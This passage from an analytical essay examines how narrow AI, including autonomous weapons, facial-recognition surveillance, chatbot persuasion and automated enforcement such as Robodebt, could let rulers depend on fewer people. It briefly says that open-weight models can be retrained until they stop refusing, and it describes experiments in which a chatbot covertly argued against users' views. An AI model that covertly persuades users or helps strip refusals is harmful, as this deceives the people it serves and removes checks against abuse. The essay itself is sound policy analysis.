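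Amodei, too, has very powerful AI in mind, but surveillance and propaganda can be done as collections of narrow tasks. A machine that plans better than every human strategist could not be narrow, but a ruler does not need one, because strategy takes only a few advisers. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, a much larger group whose refusal to obey has sometimes decided whether a government survived.

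### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A ruler with 100,000 soldiers and police who wanted to put 8,000 on the streets, as in Leipzig, would have to find the 8% most willing to shoot. If armed drones and a crew of 200 could do the job, he would need only 0.2%, and he could choose them for their loyalty years in advance.

Drones probably could not do the same job. They can kill people and destroy vehicles, but they are poor at holding a building, checking papers or taking prisoners. A ruler still needs people to clear a square without a massacre, but automation greatly reduces the number needed if the ruler will accept one.

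Armies already use some of this technology. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than 100 countries were pushing for a binding agreement, citing AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But "AI-powered" covers a wide range. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts AI in the targeting cycle as part of the autonomous weapons technology now on the battlefield. When software only suggests a target to an officer, the officer can still refuse.

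On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Most wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the final text says "elaborate". The instrument's legal status is still undecided.

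Even a strong agreement might not cover a ruler who uses these weapons against a crowd at home. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances, although a new protocol could have a wider scope. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it.

The United States plans to put its military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operation. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems for war, and nothing in the memo suggests a domestic use. A single headquarters could still reduce the number of commanders whose cooperation a plotter needs.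 Congress must authorise the command, which gives legislators a chance to set conditions. But according to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, can delegate the powers he already has.

### New people who can refuse

Automation could remove some opportunities to refuse a ruler's orders and create others, because machines need suppliers and mechanics, who can refuse to help, and some AI models turn down requests.

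A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, tested how much power a supplier has. According to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the department already used Anthropic's Claude models widely, including for intelligence analysis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar terms. Amodei refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

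The refusal covered only two uses. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential uses, PPC Land reported. He gave different reasons for the two exceptions. The German broadcaster DW quotes him as calling mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, whereas he objected that AI was not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a human in charge. More reliable AI would weaken his objection to weapons but not his objection to surveillance.

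Hegseth had acted under two laws, and courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of over-restricted models shutting down during military operations. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

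Anthropic could refuse, go to court and win one of its cases, none of which a company could expect under a dictatorship. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to choose another provider. A supplier's refusal, much as with General Xu in Beijing, therefore matters only if the government cannot find someone else. Finding a replacement is easy for face matching or message sorting, because many companies and state laboratories can build adequate tools. Relying on suppliers to refuse also raises a democratic objection, because a company that can block a tyrant's orders may be able to block those of an elected government.

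Maintainers have sometimes had more power. In February 1979, technicians of the Iranian air force mutinied at a base in Tehran, and the fighting that followed helped bring down the last government the shah had appointed. A drone fleet would also need technicians to replace batteries, update software and find spare parts, some from abroad. These technicians might not be able to stop an attack already under way, but a ruler who relied on the fleet for years would need them every week.

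Developers can also train general-purpose models to refuse certain requests, and Forethought recommends training them to refuse to help with a coup. In effect, the supplier refuses in advance. This gives little protection against narrow systems. A face-matching program receives two images and returns a score, and it has no information about what will happen to the person that could give it grounds to refuse. A ministry that prefers a language model can download one whose weights are public and retrain it until it stops refusing.

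The ruler still needs the people closest to him. Under selectorate theory, a coalition of 100 should be cheaper to keep loyal than one of 1,000, but that calculation doesn't include what each member can do. If a few officers hold the control codes for the surveillance network and the drones, any of them might be able to take over the state without first persuading thousands of soldiers. If the ruler splits the codes among rivals, several people can block his orders. Even if he keeps the codes himself, he still depends on the officers and technicians who run the machines every day.

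## What AI surveillance and persuasion do for rulers

Replacing informers and censors with software entrenches a ruler only if it makes protests less frequent or keeps the ruler in power longer. Researchers have tried to measure both effects, mostly for facial recognition and internet controls. There is reasonably good evidence that these tools reduce protest, but much weaker evidence that they keep rulers in power.

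### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct test is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compares local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. It counts 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. It also identifies 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies, out of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

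Police forces bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI works, because simply comparing places with more and less AI could make it look as if the AI caused the unrest.

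Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people protest, and the police can't control them. An algorithm searched 18 weather variables, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, for the conditions that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then asked whether the same unrest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

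unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors

"AI" is the amount of AI the police had bought by the end of the previous quarter. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and nationwide changes. If AI suppresses unrest, c should be negative.

The estimates were about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more police AI reduced the unrest caused by unrest-prone weather by a quarter. The reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues put it at half, although their coefficients imply slightly more than 60%. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest, probably because nobody has time to watch all the footage.

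Prefectures that buy a lot of AI might simply have more competent governments, so the researchers ran a placebo test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. These purchases had no significant effect on unrest. But the margins of error around the police and placebo estimates overlap, so the test is reassuring but not decisive. Past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders did not explain the result.

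The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, although it meets the usual 5% standard when population is accounted for. News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its media. If police with better technology also kept more incidents out of the news, the data would show the same pattern. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

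The study also found that a year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the best evidence that a narrow system can reduce a ruler's need for staff, but it does not show that the remaining officers are more likely to obey an order to shoot.

Beraja and colleagues deny that AI has been the main reason for China's political stability so far. The incidents they counted were local, and none came close to bringing down the government. But they describe a cycle that could strengthen AI's effect over time. Companies that won police contracts after unrest released about 49% more software products within two years, including commercial ones, and became more likely to export. Repression therefore helped pay for better AI, which the police could then buy.

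### Less protest, but no clear gain in survival

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017 to see whether such tools help dictators more generally. It used an index built from expert ratings of six practices: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, filtering the internet, shutting down the internet, and running state-controlled alternatives to social media. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%.

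When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase too, even though digital repression could have reduced the need for violence by preventing protests. Frantz and colleagues think this is probably because surveillance shows the police whom to target, so they can use violence more precisely and provoke less anger. In Egypt, for example, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

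The results on whether digital repression helps dictatorships survive are mixed. A dictatorship that scored one unit higher on digital repression than others was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. But this difference was not significant under some other statistical methods, and more repressive governments may last longer for other reasons. When Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, the estimated effect of increases in digital repression was close to zero and not statistically significant. Protesters overthrew Tunisia's government in 2011, although it had the third-highest average digital repression score of the dictatorships in the study.

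This is weak evidence about AI in either direction. Only one of the six practices is monitoring, and the data end in 2017, before most police forces had good facial recognition. With only 41 collapses in the period, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

A mathematical model helps to explain how technology could reduce protest without making a ruler safer. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020), a government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can organise. At the same time, an opposition group decides how much effort to put into organising. S is the chance that the government stops the group early, and G is the chance that the group brings down the government if it does get organised. The government's chance of falling is then:

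(1 − S) × G

Better technology makes both surveillance and organising easier. The government always responds with more preventive repression, partly because repression is easier and partly because a stronger opposition is more threatening. The effect on how much the opposition organises is uncertain, because organisers have better tools but may give up if they expect the police to catch them.

For example, suppose S is 50% and G is 20%, so the government has a 10% chance of falling. New technology then raises S to 70%. If frightened opponents make less effort and G drops to 10%, the government's chance of falling is only 3%. If instead phones and social media help those who remain and G rises to 40%, the chance is 12%, which is higher than before even though fewer movements get started.

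People notice only the movements that get started, so anyone who studies only those will underestimate how much technology helps governments. The model also gives a clearer result for tools that help only one side. Dragu and Lupu's example is facial recognition, which helps police find dissidents but does little for the dissidents. With such tools, repression rises, the opposition makes less effort, and the government becomes less likely to fall.

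That prediction supports the argument about narrow AI, but it comes from a model in which more repression improves the government's chance of stopping its opponents and never creates new ones. In reality, police sometimes arrest the wrong people, whose friends and families may then turn against the government.

### The cost of flagging the wrong people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this problem will persist as AI improves. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. Lowering that threshold catches opponents the system would otherwise miss, but it also catches more innocent people, which can cause a backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

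The dilemma is worse when real opponents are rare. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are organising against the government, and a system detects 99% of the organisers. The number of innocent people it flags depends on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
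| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the police would have to investigate about 10,000 people to find 99 organisers. At 0.01%, they would have to investigate only about 200 people, which a city police force could easily do. The table covers a single search, though. If the system checked everyone daily and its mistakes fell on different people each time, even the 0.01% rate would flag about 36,500 innocent people in a year.

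Low error rates are much easier to reach when matching a face to a photograph of a wanted person than when predicting who will organise a protest. A face match has a right answer, and an officer can check it by looking at an identity card. For protests, there are few past cases to learn from, and people change their behaviour to avoid detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention masks, coded language and moving conversations from public posts to private chats. Local officials also distort the data, because their superiors judge them on how stable their area looks.

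Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, and in November 2022 protests broke out across the country. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules. They see this as "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control until it provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosen it.

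The example shows that one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems failed to prevent mass protest. It is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The lockdowns restricted whole cities, so the protesters were not mainly people whom a prediction system had wrongly flagged as dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that economic and administrative strain also pushed the government to change course. Surveillance was more useful after the protests. Within days, The New York Times reported that police were using phone data and facial recognition to find people who had taken part. The protesters helped end the lockdown policy, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

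The calibration dilemma also matters less if the system's main purpose is to frighten people. In the worst row of the table, 99% of the people flagged are innocent, but someone who stays at home has only a 1% chance of being flagged, compared with 99% for someone who starts organising. That difference gives people a strong reason not to organise. False positives weaken this deterrent only if they become so common that obeying the government no longer keeps people safe.

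People may fear a surveillance system that barely works if they believe it works. Some governments therefore advertise their surveillance. In February 2017, during a crisis in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the government announced on the front page of its main propaganda newspaper that it had a contract with the Chinese company Huawei for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of exaggeration the "panopticon bluff" and want activists to expose it. A bluff protects rulers less reliably than a working system because it can fail suddenly once people see others protest and go unpunished.

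Some rulers also don't mind punishing innocent people. The clearest case is Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a data system that gathers information about residents and flags some for investigation. According to an official bulletin in the *China Cables*, documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in part of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and arrested 706 more.

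A system far too inaccurate for careful police was good enough for this purpose. The backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect was also easier to contain, because most of the victims belonged to minorities whose support the government did not need. But people decided to build the camps and filled them, and officials had already chosen to treat ordinary religious behaviour as suspicious. The software helped them work through a large population quickly. It is hard to say how many fewer people they would have detained without it.

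### Surveillance in use

China's surveillance system is unusually large. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) cites reports that the government had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017 and planned to have 626 million by 2020, nearly one for every two citizens. The government still uses informants and hired thugs, which suggests that cameras have replaced fewer people than one might expect from their number.

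Surveillance may do little to help rulers when enough people are angry, as in Iran. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the Iranian authorities were using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke the compulsory hijab rules. Nationwide protests still began in late December 2025. In January the government cut off the internet and its forces shot large numbers of protesters. The government put the death toll at more than 3,000, and human rights groups counted more. The government survived mainly because its forces were willing to kill, as China's had been in 1989.

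Internet shutdowns also hurt a government that depends on surveillance, because the police lose much of their information about people who can't go online, just when they need it most. Shutdowns damage the economy too. *The political economy of digital authoritarianism* (Conduit, 2025) argues that this damage limits how far even very repressive governments can go. In Zimbabwe, for example, internet restrictions hurt internet providers whose owners had supported the regime. Conduit chose Iran as her main case because it is among the least free countries and also among the most technologically advanced.

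In Russia, police use facial recognition to find individual protesters. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights. The same year, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that Moscow's cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Police made some of these arrests preventively, stopping known activists in the metro before they could reach a demonstration.

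Elected governments use the same methods. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) summarises a story reporting that Indian police have used facial recognition to identify people on their way to protests and arrest them before they arrived. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes a government that faces repeated student protests and uses AI against dissent. The United States has been testing AI surveillance at its border with Mexico since 2018. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent supporters of Hamas.

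In a democracy, though, other institutions may be able to stop the government. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment by trying to deport non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. But this protection isn't guaranteed. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) concludes that both democratic and authoritarian governments are using technology in ways that erode human rights and sometimes effectively dismantle them.

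Surveillance seems to work best together with force. In Georgia, where people have protested against an increasingly authoritarian government since late 2024, the authorities used physical violence, facial recognition and a network of AI-supported cameras. Beridze (2026), in *Wie russische Überwachungssoftware die georgische Zivilgesellschaft unterdrückt*, reports that they broke the movement. After almost 580 days, hundreds of people were still demonstrating every evening in the capital, Tbilisi, but a few hundred determined people are much less dangerous to a government than the huge crowds that came at first. The government did not have to identify every protester to shrink those crowds.

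### Systems sold abroad

A government can import this technology instead of developing it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States had 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and they bought more in years of political unrest. Mature democracies did not show that pattern, and neither did trade in other advanced technologies.

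Purchases of surveillance AI during unrest often coincided with a decline in democratic institutions. In a commentary republished by interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, Beraja and colleagues say they think this happens because a government that wants more control does several things at once, such as buying surveillance AI, weakening elections and importing weapons. They reject the conclusion that the AI caused the decline. They also found suggestive evidence that countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

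Carter and Carter come closer to measuring a causal effect. They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without the technology, using data from countries that had not received it. In autocracies, Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, more internet shutdowns and filtering, and more punishment of people for what they wrote online. They found none of these effects in democracies, and attribute the difference to courts, legislatures, independent media and active civil societies.

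This suggests that imported systems strengthen the habits a government already has. It doesn't show that AI caused the effect, because the projects covered many kinds of telecommunications equipment. It doesn't show that the governments lasted longer as a result, either. Carter and Carter also point out that some governments bought surveillance tools and then struggled to use them.

Researchers disagree about whether China is deliberately spreading its methods. In *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, found no apparent unified Chinese strategy to export repression. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, goes further, arguing that earlier studies substantially overstate how much repression China exports. The seller's motives matter much less to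 the people under surveillance than how the buyer uses the system, since a company interested only in profit can still equip a secret police force.

### Persuasion

Rulers would need less surveillance if AI could persuade people to support them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

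In those conversations, AI could argue its case directly. A ruler might prefer to influence people without their noticing, for instance by building a political slant into a chatbot people use for homework or recipes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something similar in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In their eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

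The gap may exist partly because people received different amounts of persuasion. Someone who rarely asks a chatbot about economic policy will rarely hear its arguments, while an open conversation can focus entirely on that subject. A government could also slant a chatbot's answers on many topics at once for years, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up. Still, the result counts against the fear that a biased assistant could quietly change a population's views within a few months.

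Open persuasion is more powerful, but it works only if people talk to the chatbot. Participants in an experiment have little reason to distrust a chatbot, whereas citizens of a dictatorship know who controls the state's version and may only pretend to agree with it. Agreeing with a single policy is also much weaker than being loyal to a ruler. A shift of even a few points could decide an election, so persuasion may be most useful to an elected leader who is trying to weaken democracy and still has to win votes.

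Persuasion also depends more on broad AI than surveillance does. A face-matching program needs no knowledge of politics, but a program that debates well has to understand and answer unexpected objections. Using a chatbot only for propaganda counts as a narrow use here, but a much simpler system probably couldn't replace it. Censorship is easier to automate than persuasion and may help a dictator more. A government can survive without winning over the people who dislike it, as long as they can't find out how many others agree with them.

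## Automated enforcement

Automated enforcement means detecting a breach, deciding on it and imposing the penalty with little or no human judgement. A government that wants to control its opponents has to judge and punish them as well as find them, and when officials do this work themselves, they have many chances to let people off. Governments also use automated enforcement on many people who are not dissidents, and much of the best evidence about it comes from its use on drivers and benefit claimants.

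### Detecting, deciding and penalising

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can do all three. The camera photographs a car that enters the junction after the light turns red, software looks up the number plate to find the owner, and a machine prints and posts the fine.

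Machines are good at imposing penalties that need only a change in a record, such as taking money from an account, cancelling a licence or blocking someone at a border. The more a person's life depends on such records, the more an automated penalty can hurt them. Machines other than autonomous weapons are bad at imposing penalties that require force.

Surveillance alone may not lead to any action. London has cameras everywhere, but *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) points out that nobody watches the footage, even when the owner of a stolen bicycle wants it checked. Advising an official also differs from automated enforcement. A tax inspector who receives a list of suspicious returns and investigates each one still makes the decision.

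Speed cameras show that automated enforcement can be fairly harmless, since the fines are usually modest and drivers can contest them. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives the example of a driver whose wife has just gone into labour, which a court can take into account but the camera can't.

Automatic account freezes are harder to classify. Suppose a bank's software blocks an account because of a suspicious payment, and an employee looks at the case a week later. The customer can't pay rent that week, so in practice the penalty has come before the decision, though the bank would call the freeze a precaution. If the state requires such freezes, they belong under automated enforcement, even when someone reviews them afterwards.

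An official who approves thousands of cases without seeing the reasons for them is not exercising judgement, unlike Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked about 40 red-light cases each morning and rejected about 20% of them. Hartzog and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when one suspects a fault. An accurate system would also justify a high approval rate, so the rate doesn't prove on its own that an official has stopped thinking. It is more useful to ask whether the official has the time, information and authority to reject a case.

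Some technology makes a rule impossible to break, such as software that stops a drone from flying near an airport. Custers and other legal scholars call this technoregulation. It leaves no offence to detect and no case for a court to hear. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) observes that Rosa Parks would never get to the front of the bus under such a system.

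### Why leave some lawbreakers unpunished?

The argument against perfect enforcement has three premises: imperfect enforcement and human discretion protect people from bad laws, automation removes both, and any later ruler can use the machinery as effectively as the government that built it. If all three are true, even a good government creates a danger by automating the enforcement of good laws.

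Changes in American law offer some evidence that imperfect enforcement is valuable. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Marlinspike (2013) notes that Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but sodomy laws had made gay relationships illegal there until 2001. He argues that if the police had caught everyone who broke those laws, few people would have known a gay couple, and voters would have had little reason to change their minds. He says the same about marijuana in Colorado and Washington. Schneier adds, in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*, that there has to be a period in which something is illegal but increasingly tolerated, so that people can see it does little harm.

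Custers compares this process to evolution, with small deviations from the rules acting like mutations. Most are useless or harmful, but a legal system needs some of them to evolve. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many of those countries later repealed them.

Discretion also matters because legislators have usually written laws on the assumption that the police would enforce them only some of the time. Hartzog and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that a continuous monitoring system could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets during a one-hour trip. Oei and Ring (2019), in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, describe a "space to fall short" that people have when nobody enforces a rule. Thomas (2024), in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, argues that the state has a duty to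 avoid maximal enforcement.

These arguments do not show that people should be able to break every law. Few people would want a state to allow murders it could prevent, and Custers denies that there is a general right to break the law. The history is also more complicated than Marlinspike suggests, because gay Americans campaigned openly for decades and voters could see what happened in states and countries that had already changed their laws.

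Strict enforcement can even speed up reform. In his 1869 inaugural address, Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get rid of bad laws than to enforce them stringently. Grant's claim is plausible when a law affects most voters. A speed limit would not last long if every driver were fined every day. The claim is much less plausible for laws against a small minority, such as the sodomy laws, because strict enforcement would mainly remove the people most likely to campaign for repeal.

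In the same essay, Marlinspike also worries that a government that could see everything could punish anyone it chose, because federal criminal law is so large that almost everyone has probably broken some part of it. The danger here is perfect detection combined with selective punishment. A ruler may prefer selective punishment because it spares supporters and keeps everyone else afraid.

Programmers can build leniency into automated enforcement. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But whoever controls the program sets that leniency for everyone and can withdraw it overnight. When humans enforce the law, thousands of officers and clerks can each be lenient, and a ruler who wants to stop them has to find and discipline them one at a time. Courts may not make up for the lost leniency. Fallon argues in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*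 that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches in the United States, gives no protection against technology that detects only illegal conduct.

The premise about later rulers is plausible for software, because its rules are easy to change. It proves less than it seems to, since a determined ruler could also build a new system. An existing system mainly saves the ruler time and offers a chance to skip the stage at which people might notice and object.

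### Mild penalties and near-certain detection

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that governments can trade the chance of punishment against its severity. In the simplest version, the expected cost of an offence is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. A fine of 10,000 with a 1% chance of detection costs an offender 100 on average. If the chance rises to 95%, a fine of about 105 has the same expected cost.

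| Chance of detection | Fine that gives an expected cost of 100 | People fined per 1,000 offences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 95% | about 105 | 950 |

A government collects about 100,000 whether it fines ten people 10,000 each or 950 people 105 each, but the ten may become martyrs, whereas the 950 are merely annoyed. Automatically taking 105 from everyone at an illegal demonstration could give a ruler mild, cheap and almost total control, without trials, prison cells or beaten students for journalists to photograph.

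Better detection also raises the limit on how much a government can deter. At 95% detection, a fine of 2,000 costs an offender 1,900 on average. To match that average at 1% detection, the fine would have to be 190,000, which most people could never pay.

The arithmetic depends on people knowing the odds and caring only about the average cost. In *Man versus Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) tested a similar case in Fresno, California, where the city limits when residents can water their lawns. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households apparently broke the rules, but the city punished only 0.4% of violations. The researchers then randomly assigned nearly 100,000 households to ordinary inspections or to smart meters that detected every violation, and varied the size of the fines.

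Households subject to automated enforcement committed 17% fewer violations, and lower fines worked as well as higher ones. This fits the idea that mild penalties are enough when detection is certain. But most violations still happened, even though detection had become 250 times more likely. Many people seem to have preferred paying a fine to having a brown lawn, and a small fine for attending a protest might work no better on people who care deeply about the cause.

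The experiment was also a political failure. The share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14.3%, and calls to complain about or dispute enforcement rose by 1,102%. Wealthy households and heavy water users complained more often. The city suspended the fines, weakened the rules and finally adopted new ones that essentially outlawed automated enforcement. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, a review of the study, Van Doren suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy". Fresno's residents apparently preferred limited enforcement. They could end automated enforcement because the city had to listen to them, which a dictatorship does not have to do.

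### When the system accuses the wrong people

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded repayment of welfare benefits that people had supposedly received in error. Its central mistake was to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year and compare the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

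Officials had compared the same records for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look into a case. They reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people online. Many letters went to old addresses, and if nobody answered, the system could raise a debt and add a 10% penalty.

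In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Federal Court judge Beach found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also wrote that many documented deaths were connected to the debts. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reported that one woman lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

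Newspapers exposed the errors within four months of the full launch, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted the department's misleading account of its legal position. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected the averaging, but the tribunal did not publish their decisions, and the department corrected only the individual cases. Outside lawyers concluded in a 2018 draft that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, officials set out to recalculate her debt to zero so that no judge would rule on the method. A second court case forced them to stop using it.

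Compensation has taken even longer. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. The court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the royal commission referred for investigation had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Neither will face criminal charges as a result of that inquiry.

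Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' and could find people guilty of fraud without anyone reading the file. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, and the agency took it from wages and tax refunds. In a later review, the agency found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement did not prevent errors on a large scale. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after accused claimants had sued, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

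The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was only partly a software failure. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the selected cases without knowing why the model had picked them. They then applied a very harsh rule under which a small mistake, such as a missing signature, could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, including some whose trouble began before the model existed.

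None of these systems needed much intelligence, and Robodebt's averaging could be done in a spreadsheet. They caused harm because they acted quickly, had legal power and were assumed to be correct. AI extends automated enforcement to breaches that software could not previously detect, such as an uncovered head or a forbidden joke.

### When the system does what its operators want

Better software would have prevented much of the harm in Australia and Michigan. Elsewhere, the operators wanted the harmful result, so better software would have increased the harm.

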